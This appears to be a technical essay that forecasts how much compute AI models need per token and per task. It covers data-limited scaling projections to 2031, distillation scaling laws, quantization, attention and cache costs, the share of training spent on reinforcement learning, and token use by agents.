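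Bryant and Liu also consider a developer who must buy data and compute from the same budget. As data becomes more expensive, the developer does best to use less of it, train for more epochs and choose a smaller model. They chose the overfitting constants in that example for illustration, so it is little guide to how large a shortage would have to be before models shrank. Neither paper tests its law against the other's. Both rely on small models, and Lovelace and colleagues caution that their exponents may not hold at the scale of leading models.

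### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov's 2026 projection of the largest models up to 2031 combines sparsity, memory and the supply of text. The training budgets are based on estimates of the electricity and chips that a leading company could devote to three months of pretraining at 40% utilisation. Nesov assumes the company has up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. If it needs more, it makes up the shortage equally by repeating data and by training a larger model. For example, a company that needed 25 times as much data as it had would train a model five times larger than it otherwise would, for five epochs.

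Nesov loosely bases this rule on the results of Lovelace and colleagues, who do not state it. In a rough check using their coefficients, the shortage is about 16-fold with 10¹⁹ FLOP and 250 million unique tokens. An equal split then gives 1.7 billion parameters and four epochs, which falls between their two recommendations of 1 billion parameters for six epochs and 3 billion for two.

The rule has a simple consequence for the runtime exponent. With unlimited data, the best model has √(C/6r) parameters and trains on √(Cr/6) tokens. Dividing those tokens by the unique supply U gives the shortage, and multiplying the parameters by its square root gives:

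> **N = (C/6)^(3/4) ÷ (r^(1/4) × U^(1/2))**

Once data has run out, F grows as C^0.75 if the sparsity ratio and the supply of data stay the same. If the company made up the whole shortage by repeating data, the exponent would stay at 0.5. If it never repeated data, the exponent would be 1, because the number of tokens could not grow and all extra compute would have to go into a larger model.

The table below gives Nesov's figures for each year, with parameters in trillions. The last column is the most parameters the hardware could serve at the target speed.

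| Year | Pretraining FLOP | Sparsity ratio | Active, unlimited data | Active, limited data | Epochs | Total | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 10 | 20 to 27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.4 | 22 | 2.9 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 30 | 8.3 | 26 | 3.1 | 790 | 2,900 |
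| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 12 | 48 | 3.9 | 1,400 | at least 2,900 |

Between 2026 and 2031, training compute grows 169-fold. The square-root rule alone would take the model from 1.3 trillion to 17 trillion active parameters. The move to a higher sparsity ratio lowers this to 12 trillion, and the shortage of data raises it to 48 trillion. Nesov does not express the result as an exponent, but it is easy to work out:

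> with unlimited data: ln(12/1.3) ÷ ln(169) ≈ **0.43**
>
> with 200 trillion unique tokens: ln(48/1.3) ÷ ln(169) ≈ **0.70**

In the projection, compute per token grows 37-fold, compared with 13-fold under the square-root rule. A forecaster using the rule would therefore overestimate the number of workers a given stock of chips could run in 2031 by a factor of about 2.8. From 2028 on, the sparsity ratio is constant and the exponent is 0.75, as the formula implies.

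### How much the projection depends on its assumptions

The 2031 figure depends much more on the supply of data, and on how the company deals with a shortage, than on the exact effect of sparsity. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Active parameters in 2031 | Runtime exponent, 2026 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's projection | 48 trillion | 0.70 |
| Smaller effect of sparsity on the ratio (1.8 and 2.1 times instead of 3 and 6) | 62 trillion | 0.70 |
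| Four times as much unique data | 24 trillion | 0.57 |
| Whole shortage met by repetition | 12 trillion | 0.43 |
| Whole shortage met by a larger model | 180 trillion | 0.96 |

The exponent barely changes in the second row because the 2026 model is larger too, at 1.7 trillion active parameters. At a sparsity ratio of 30, the model in the last row would have more than 5 quadrillion total parameters. That is well above the memory limit for 2030, so the company would have to make the model less sparse.

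The equal split may underestimate how fast model size grows with compute. It assumes that the number of epochs rises steadily with compute, but the number does not rise in the recommendations of Lovelace and colleagues. With strong weight decay and 500 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs under their law is four at both 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the extra compute goes into making the model three times larger, which implies an exponent of 1. With the usual weight decay, the number of epochs falls from five to two, and the model grows even faster than compute. These results cover narrow ranges and very small models, but they suggest that the exponent could exceed 0.75 during a severe data shortage if regularisation does not improve.

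One commenter on Nesov's posts pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their datasets are, and that images, video and code from their own users could make them very large. In that case, the shortage would come later and the exponent would stay closer to one half. Another commenter suspected that datasets of tens of trillions of tokens already repeat much of the same information, since ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more about what buildings are for than the first few did. A second or third pass through such a dataset might then be worth much less than the 2023 experiments suggest, because those used less than a trillion tokens. The commenter thought this would be easy to test. If the suspicion is right, companies will gain less from repeating data and will have to make up more of the shortage with larger models.

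Nesov had noted that the charts seem to imply unlimited gains from unlimited sparsity, given enough data. A commenter objected that this is true of almost any method, because with unlimited data a developer could build a giant table of questions and answers and look them up with almost no computation, so nothing about real networks follows from the unlimited case. The hardware of 2030 could serve models with sparsity ratios of 45 to 70, but Nesov considers such extreme sparsity too risky for the largest model a company has ever attempted.

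The commenter who thought the companies' datasets could be very large also wanted the projection to use Farseer, the scaling law in which the best tokens-per-parameter ratio rises with compute. Nesov expects the ratio to stay fairly stable and kept it fixed for each level of sparsity. This choice matters less than it would with unlimited data, because N falls only as the fourth root of r when data is short. If the best ratio in 2031 were four times higher than Nesov assumes, the model would have 34 trillion active parameters instead of 48 trillion, and the exponent would be 0.63.

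Another objection is that Nesov's figures are all for pretraining. One commenter suggested that companies may prefer much smaller models if future progress depends on spending much more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. A model has to generate enormous numbers of tokens during reinforcement learning, so a large model becomes expensive long before it has any users.

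## Distilling large models into small ones

In distillation, a developer trains a large model, the teacher, and then uses its outputs to train a small one, the student. This weakens the link between training compute and running cost, because the student gets part of its ability from the teacher's training but needs only enough compute per token for its own size.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

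In ordinary pretraining, a model learns at each point only which token came next. If a text continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", a model that thought Sydney was the likeliest answer gets no credit for preferring it to Tuesday. A teacher gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 of them in the open Qwen3 models from Alibaba, so it also shows which wrong answers are nearly right. The student learns by minimising the following, averaged over all positions in the text:

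> **distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for it)**

To do this, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, not just its answers. In the simplest form, both models must also divide text into the same tokens. The developer has to either run the teacher over all the student's training text or use outputs saved from an earlier run.

The other version needs only the teacher's text output. The teacher answers a large set of questions, the developer usually throws out the wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as it would on any text. A company can do this with a rival's model even if it can only query it.

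A student trained this way never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this problem grows over long tasks, as each error takes the student further from its training data. The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used both methods for its smaller models.

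Scoring every token gives the student far more information than reinforcement learning, where a whole attempt may receive a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a Qwen3 experiment on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher.

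### What to count as training compute

For a teacher with N_T parameters trained on D_T tokens, and a student with N_S parameters trained on D_S tokens, the whole chain takes:

> **C = 6·N_T·D_T + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_S·D_S**

The three terms are training the teacher, running it over the student's text, and training the student. None of them changes the compute needed to run the student, which is F = 2N_S. Running the teacher over the text often takes more compute than training the student. It does so whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

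Suppose a Chinchilla-optimal teacher has a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, and its student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The student takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. What the square-root rule predicts depends on which compute the forecaster puts into it:

| What C includes | C (FLOP) | F under the rule | Actual F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's run alone | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 times lower |
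| Student's run and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 times lower |
| Whole chain | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 11 times lower |

Ordinary overtraining causes the gap in the first row, since the student sees 100 tokens per parameter. The rest of the gap in the later rows comes from distillation. Takeoff forecasters should normally use the last row, because the largest training run they project is the teacher's.

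The student also arrives later. If the teacher took 100 days to train, the same chips at the same efficiency would need another 22 days to produce the student. Until then, the developer can run only as many workers as the teacher's size allows. (The delay is much shorter if a small pretrained model already exists and needs only some text from the teacher.)

Whether distillation changes the runtime exponent, and not just the level of F, depends on how student size grows with teacher size. If N_S grows as N_T to the power s, and the teacher's training dominates C and follows the rule, then:

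> **F ∝ C^(s/2)**

If a student is always a tenth of its teacher's size, the exponent stays at 0.5, but if students stayed the same size while teachers grew, it would be zero. The exponent therefore depends on how much smaller than its teacher a student can be and still learn from it.

### When a teacher helps

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of distillation. The team, at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they took six Chinchilla-optimal teachers and varied the students' size and training text at fixed compute. In another, they fixed the students and varied the teachers. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

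A teacher's size and training text turned out to matter only through its loss, L_T. The student's loss is:

> **L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ**
>
> where **g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)**

L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the runs (α and β differ from those in the Chinchilla law). The bracket with N_S and D_S measures how hard it is for the student to imitate a teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%. It never predicts a lower loss for a student than for its teacher, although a few students in the experiments did beat their teachers.

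The formula also accounts for the "capacity gap", the finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As L_T falls, the first term lowers the student's loss by the same amount. But g rises, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to imitate. Once the teacher is much better than the student could have become by itself, the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T, and the student gets worse. The effect depends on the difference in learning ability between teacher and student, and size is only one part of that ability.

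Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student up to some compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Above that budget, ordinary training does at least as well. If the developer has to train a teacher just for one student, ordinary training always does better. In that case the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because running a much larger one over all the student's training text takes too much compute.

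So distillation is worthwhile when a company wants the teacher model for other reasons, or wants to train many students from it. It lets a small model reach a given loss with less training of its own, but it cannot reduce the loss below what ordinary training on enough text would reach at the same model size. Using a teacher therefore doesn't reduce the size of the smallest model that can match a given loss.

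Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The two best teachers each lowered the student's perplexity on text like its training data by 4.3%, from 12.2 to about 11.7. One of them had taken 13 times as much compute to train as the student. Training without a teacher on 80 billion tokens lowered perplexity to 11.5, so either teacher helped less than 60% more text did. Gains on other kinds of text were larger, up to 8.9%.

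They also saw the capacity gap. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's benchmark scores by 4.3%, one with 3.8 billion parameters raised them by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion parameters raised them by 2.8%.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) reports that the best teacher size grows in proportion to student size, which makes s equal to 1. If this pattern holds at larger scales, distillation leaves the exponent near one half. But the law comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, with an extension to 7 billion, so it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also found that a stronger teacher's advantages can outweigh the capacity gap on tasks the student could not already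 handle, largely because it provides more usable training data.

### Distilled reasoning models

The most striking examples of distillation are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 is a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained existing dense Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

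| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
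| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student comes closest to R1 on AIME, but R1 is so sparse that this student still needs 86% as much compute per token. The Llama student needs nearly twice as much as R1. The advantage of both students is that they need less memory. The smaller students save compute but lose more of R1's ability.

Distillation still gave these students abilities that would have been hard to reach through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Early attempts at reinforcement learning with a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a sparse 16-billion-parameter one did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores.

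A later study found much less benefit from a large teacher. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 combinations. The teachers had learned school and competition mathematics by reinforcement learning. A student with a teacher of its own size scored within half a percentage point of the same model trained directly by reinforcement learning. Teachers larger than the student added little and sometimes did harm. The smallest student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest student reached 87.3% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher.

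The two results probably differ because the tasks differed. Bao and colleagues used problems that even small models could learn from by trial and error, so a large teacher model was of little extra help. R1's long reasoning came from a training run that DeepSeek could not repeat successfully on small models.

The length of the teacher's reasoning also affects how much a student learns. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small students that learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long chains. But reasoning can also be too short. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with nearly equal accuracy, one of which had learned to write concisely. The concise teacher's student scored 56.88% and the other's scored 58.96%, probably because a small model needs the steps that a concise teacher skips.

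### Whether the student can do the teacher's job

The students distilled from R1 lost much more of its ability on harder problems than on easier ones. The smallest solved 86% as many MATH-500 problems as R1 but only 26% as many LiveCodeBench problems. A forecaster who divides the available compute by the student's F and treats the result as the number of R1-level workers would greatly overestimate how much programming they could do.

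A better calculation gives the student the work it can do and leaves the rest to the teacher. Let s now stand for the student's share of the teacher's work, and k for how many times less compute it needs per token. If both models use the same number of tokens on a task, the number of workers grows by a factor of:

> **1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)**

With a student ten times cheaper that can do 80% of the work, the same chips run 3.6 times as many workers, not ten times as many. Even if the student cost nothing to run, the factor could not exceed five. Applied to the R1 students, with each student's score divided by the teacher's as the share s, the formula gives:

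| Student | Compute per token compared with R1 | Workers, MATH-500 problems | Workers, LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 1.2 times less | 1.2 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| 14 billion | 2.6 times less | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 billion | 5.3 times less | 4.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 billion | 25 times less | 5.8 times | 1.3 times |

On programming, no student more than doubles the workforce. These figures are generous because they are based on the assumptions that the student solves only problems the teacher can also solve, and that the developer knows in advance which problems to give the student. If the student has to try every problem first, its failures waste compute, and someone has to notice them.

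Distilled models have other weaknesses on long tasks. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter search agent into one with 1.7 billion, using questions that require facts from several documents. The student scored 47.9% to the teacher's 60.3%, and searched 1.89 times per question to the teacher's 3.02. The teacher often answered from memory during the demonstrations, and a student that copies this habit lacks the teacher's memory. In examples from *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), students trained on a teacher's text kept repeating almost the same search, in one case even after recognising that it had failed.

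Developers usually keep only the teacher's successes as training examples, which makes the student worse at hard cases. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) points out that developers who do this learn nothing from the teacher's failures, so each new student lacks examples of the same difficult situations.

A small student can match its teacher on narrow tasks. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying. A small model may also catch up with an older large one across a range of routine work. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, on 30 tool-use tasks. Gemma and GPT-5 each completed about 60%, but Gemma, run on rented chips, cost roughly a third as much per completed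 task. This is weak evidence about distillation, because GPT-5 was several months older and was not Gemma's teacher, but it suggests that small models can cheaply take over work that recently needed a large one.

Hard tasks matter most for takeoff forecasts, and students are least likely to manage the ones a new teacher has only just become able to do. Distillation can therefore greatly increase the number of AI workers on tasks AI has already mastered, but the number on the newest tasks still depends on the teacher's F.

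### Lower precision and pruning

Developers can also compress a model without making a separate student. Quantization stores and processes the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters that contribute little. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained compressed models from scratch and found that each method acts as a constant multiplier on the number of parameters in the loss law. If each parameter is worth 0.75 of an ordinary one, a third more parameters makes up for it. The multiplier does not change with N or, in their tests, with the amount of text, so the runtime exponent stays the same.

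Using 4 bits instead of 16 for both the parameters and the numbers passing between layers gives a multiplier of 0.747. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast, the net saving at equal quality is 4 × 0.747, or about threefold. Going lower does not help on the same assumption: the saving is 2.3-fold at 2 bits and almost nothing at 1 bit. Pruning three quarters of the parameters saves about 2.5-fold, if the chips can skip the missing ones. (Quantization makes each operation cheaper without reducing their number, so in the worker calculation it belongs with the speed of the chips and not with F.)

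Some of the saving from lower precision is already in use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists many open models that come in 8-bit versions, including several from Qwen, and a few in a 4-bit format. A forecaster who starts from a 4-bit model can expect little further saving.

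## Long reasoning traces and the cost of a finished task

The square-root rule predicts the compute needed for one token. The number of AI workers depends on the compute needed to finish a task:

> **FLOP per task = F × tokens per task**

The square-root rule covers only the compute per token, not the number of tokens a model generates to finish a task. That number has become much more important since OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Reasoning models like o1 write a reasoning trace before they answer, and each token in the trace takes about as much compute as a token in the answer.

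A small model uses less compute per token than a large one, but a long reasoning trace can cancel that saving. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model a tenth of the size needs 10,000. The large model uses 2 × 10¹² × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The small one uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 10,000, which is also 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

If tokens per task grow as C^t, then FLOP per task grows as C^(a+t), where C is training compute and a is the runtime exponent. With a = 0.5 and t = 0.5, compute per task grows in proportion to training compute, so a stock of chips that grows at the same rate runs no more workers than before. If larger models solve problems in fewer tokens, t is negative and the number of workers grows faster than under the square-root rule. The Chinchilla law doesn't predict t, so a forecaster has to measure it.

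### Attention over a long text

Long traces also make each token more expensive, because of attention. In every layer, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, which gives each earlier token a weight, and then adds up their values using those weights. Both steps take one multiplication and one addition for every number in every key or value. In standard attention, a key or a value has as many numbers as the model's width, so the formula that Epoch AI uses for attention becomes:

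> **attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × layers × context length × width**

A model of Chinchilla's shape, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, needs 2.6 million FLOP for each earlier token. This matches the usual 2N, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, when the token has about 53,000 others before it. (The accounting of Kaplan and colleagues has a 2 in place of the 4. That is right for the average over a whole text, since a typical token has only half the text before it.)

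For a trace of T tokens that starts from a short prompt, the total is:

> **2NT × (1 + T/2L)**, where L is the context length at which attention matches 2N

For the Chinchilla-shaped model, attention adds 9% to the compute for a 10,000-token trace and 94% to the compute for a 100,000-token trace. The longer trace has ten times as many tokens but therefore takes about 18 times as much compute.

Larger models can handle longer texts before attention dominates. In the usual design, N is about 12 × layers × width², which makes L about six times the width. If width and depth grow together, a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters is 4.6 times as wide, and L rises to about 250,000 tokens. At a fixed context length, attention compute grows as N^(2/3), or as C^(1/3) under the square-root rule. Long contexts therefore raise F but not the runtime exponent, provided context length stops growing.

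Context windows have kept getting longer so far. Kaplan and colleagues used at most 1,024 tokens in 2020, while Epoch AI gives limits of about a million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude models. At a million tokens, attention in the Chinchilla-shaped model would take 19 times as much compute as everything else. For prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by 50%, but Anthropic charges the same price at any length. Epoch AI points out that prices need not follow the cost of running the models.

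### Storing and reading the key-value cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the chips store them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recalculating them. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips have to read the whole cache for every new token.

With standard attention, the cache holds 2 × layers × width numbers per token. For the Chinchilla-shaped model, at one byte per number, this comes to 1.3 megabytes per token. A user with 100,000 tokens of context therefore has a cache of 131 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the model itself. Users served together share each reading of the parameters, but each user's cache has to be read separately.

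One of the GB200 racks in Nesov's projection could hold the model and the caches of about 10,000 users with 1,000 tokens each, or of about 100 users with 100,000 tokens each. Either way, the rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory and produce one more token per user. At best, it generates about 420,000 tokens per second with the shorter contexts and 4,200 with the longer ones. The longer contexts only about triple the FLOP per token, so a forecast based on FLOP alone would miss most of this 100-fold fall.

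Epoch AI found a smaller but still large effect for Kimi K2.6, which has a much more compact cache. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce this much:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Much of the 40-fold fall comes from processing the prompt, because the longest prompts have 16 times as many tokens as the shortest for the same amount of output. An agent with most of its prompt already cached would slow down less.

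The effect is visible even in short texts. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured the energy use of coding models and found that energy per generated token rose over the course of answers up to 2,000 tokens long. The increase varied by model, and other hardware overheads may have contributed to it.

Some designs shrink the cache without reducing the arithmetic, and some even add to it. In grouped-query attention, several queries share one key and one value, so the cache holds fewer keys and values but the model makes just as many comparisons. Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention, which stores a single compressed list for each token in each layer. Its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, 37 times less than in the Chinchilla-shaped model. But latent attention also roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic when the model is generating text. This is usually worthwhile,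 because memory bandwidth is scarcer than arithmetic at that stage.

To reduce both, a model has to look back at fewer tokens. One method is a sliding window, in which some layers use only the most recent part of the text. If 60 of the 80 layers in the Chinchilla-shaped model looked back at most 4,000 tokens, the attention arithmetic and the cache would both be 3.6 times smaller at a context of 100,000 tokens. Another method, sparse attention, selects the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. This reduces arithmetic and reading, but the chips may still have to store the whole cache in case a later token needs it. With either method, the model can miss something important that it wrote much earlier, which is a particular risk in a long chain of reasoning.

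### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute but not to the number of parameters. If reinforcement learning takes a share r of C, only (1 − r)C is left for pretraining, and the Chinchilla recipe gives:

> **N = √((1 − r)C/120)**

At a constant r, the model is smaller by the same proportion at every scale, and the runtime exponent stays at 0.5. With half of all compute going to reinforcement learning, for example, the model has 29% fewer parameters. The exponent changes only while r is changing, as in these examples of a 100-fold increase in C:

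| Share of reinforcement learning, start to end | Growth in F | Runtime exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1% | 10 times | 0.50 |
| 1% to 50% | 7.1 times | 0.43 |
| 1% to 90% | 3.2 times | 0.25 |

The share rose quickly at first. The Decoder reported a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that reasoning training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it could reach the total training compute of leading models within about a year. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year after that. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. If the share settles at around one half, its only effect on F is the one-time reduction of 29%.

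Whether it rises further depends on what developers get for the extra compute. Ord has argued elsewhere that they get little. In two charts OpenAI published of o1's scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects that this estimate relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods have since made reinforcement learning more efficient. In one smaller-scale comparison, scores rose with compute more than twice as fast under a newer method as under an older one.

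The formula probably overestimates model size when r is high. Extra parameters make both reinforcement learning and serving more expensive, so developers who plan to do a lot of reinforcement learning have a reason to choose a model smaller than the Chinchilla size for their pretraining budget.

Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning works largely by enabling models to use longer outputs well. A higher r therefore reduces F slightly but can greatly increase the number of tokens per task.

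### How many tokens a task takes

In 2025 Epoch AI found that models' answers to benchmark questions were getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives the growth as a factor of about 2.2 a year for non-reasoning models and about five a year for reasoning models. Pretraining compute grew by a factor of about five a year between 2020 and 2024, according to another Epoch AI estimate that Ord cites. These rates imply that t was about 0.5 for non-reasoning models and about 1 for reasoning models. With a runtime exponent of 0.5, the compute per answer would have grown roughly in proportion to C for non-reasoning models and to C^1.5 for reasoning models.

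Extending that trend very far would be a mistake. Reasoning models were new, so their traces grew from a low base, and five more years of fivefold annual growth would make them over 3,000 times longer. The models were also getting better, so the longer answers are not directly comparable to the short ones. Still, reasoning can make the same model use far more tokens. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 7.4 million tokens without reasoning and 160 million with it, about 22 times as many.

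Agents use far more tokens than models that only answer questions. An agent works in rounds, reading the task, using a tool such as a code editor, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, a problem took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

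Most of these are input tokens, because each round feeds the full history back into the model. If an agent works for 50 rounds and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final text is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million input tokens. With a key-value cache, the chips do the full arithmetic, F per token, only for the 100,000 new tokens. For the other 96% of the input, they only have to store and read the cache. Ignoring attention, multiplying F by the total token count would overestimate the arithmetic 25-fold.

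*The AI Era's Lines of Code (2026)*, which reviews studies of coding agents, reports that accumulated context and cache reads account for most of the cost as well as most of the tokens. Cutting the context does not always reduce the cost. In one experiment, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra rounds to find and reread what was missing.

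Tokens per task are hard to forecast partly because models waste them. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models often viewed and edited the same files again. On the 100 problems that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. The models apparently couldn't reliably detect when they should stop.

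The other difficulty is that human working time is a poor guide to token use. Experts' estimates of how long a professional would need for each problem correlated only weakly with the tokens used (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A forecaster who assumes a fixed number of tokens per hour of human work is therefore averaging over tasks that differ widely in token use.

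Research tasks can also require compute that token counts leave out. An agent doing machine-learning research has to run experiments, and the spending-based measure of AI research ability from the evaluation group METR (2026) accounts for their cost. For such work, F × tokens per task is a lower bound on the compute.

### Whether newer models need fewer tokens

Newer models generally use fewer tokens to reach the same level of performance on the same task. The clearest example from Epoch AI is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, at its low setting, needed only about 5 million to reach that score. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was priced higher. If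 the higher price partly reflects a larger model, some of the saving in tokens came from a higher F.

*GardenBench (2026)*, a small daily test of language models, shows a similar contrast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on average, while Kimi K2, an older Chinese model, wrote more than 3,000 for about the same accuracy. Differences between developers may explain part of this gap. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that leading companies' closed models used far fewer tokens than open models on simple knowledge questions that need hardly any reasoning. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, even though it came out later.

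Users often put the saving toward better results. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that newer models scored higher at any given number of tokens, but generally took more tokens to reach their peak scores. The best results on hard tasks can therefore take more tokens each year, even as matching older results takes fewer. A model with shorter outputs can also solve fewer tasks. On the 119 tasks of *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a test of repairs to scientific software, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40.3% with much shorter outputs.

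Records of output per request don't show whether tokens per task are rising or falling, because a request is usually much smaller than a task. In *A Year in LLM Serving (2026)*, the median output per request fell from a few hundred tokens to below 100 over the year, while the median input stayed in the thousands. Tokens per task could still have risen, since an agent that makes 50 short requests to repair one fault would lower the median output per request while using more tokens for the repair as a whole.

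### Tokens in a working day

Estimates of the number of tokens in a day of human-equivalent work vary widely. An online forecast of AI's electricity use first put eight hours of work at between 40 million and 1.3 billion tokens. A commenter replied with figures from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, whose analysts had used Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models, make charts and analyse company earnings. Eight hours' worth of this work cost roughly $7 to $30. At the firm's estimated average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is some 7 to 30 million tokens. The forecast's author then lowered the central estimate from about 140 million to about 10 million, but still allowed for up to around 100 million on harder work.

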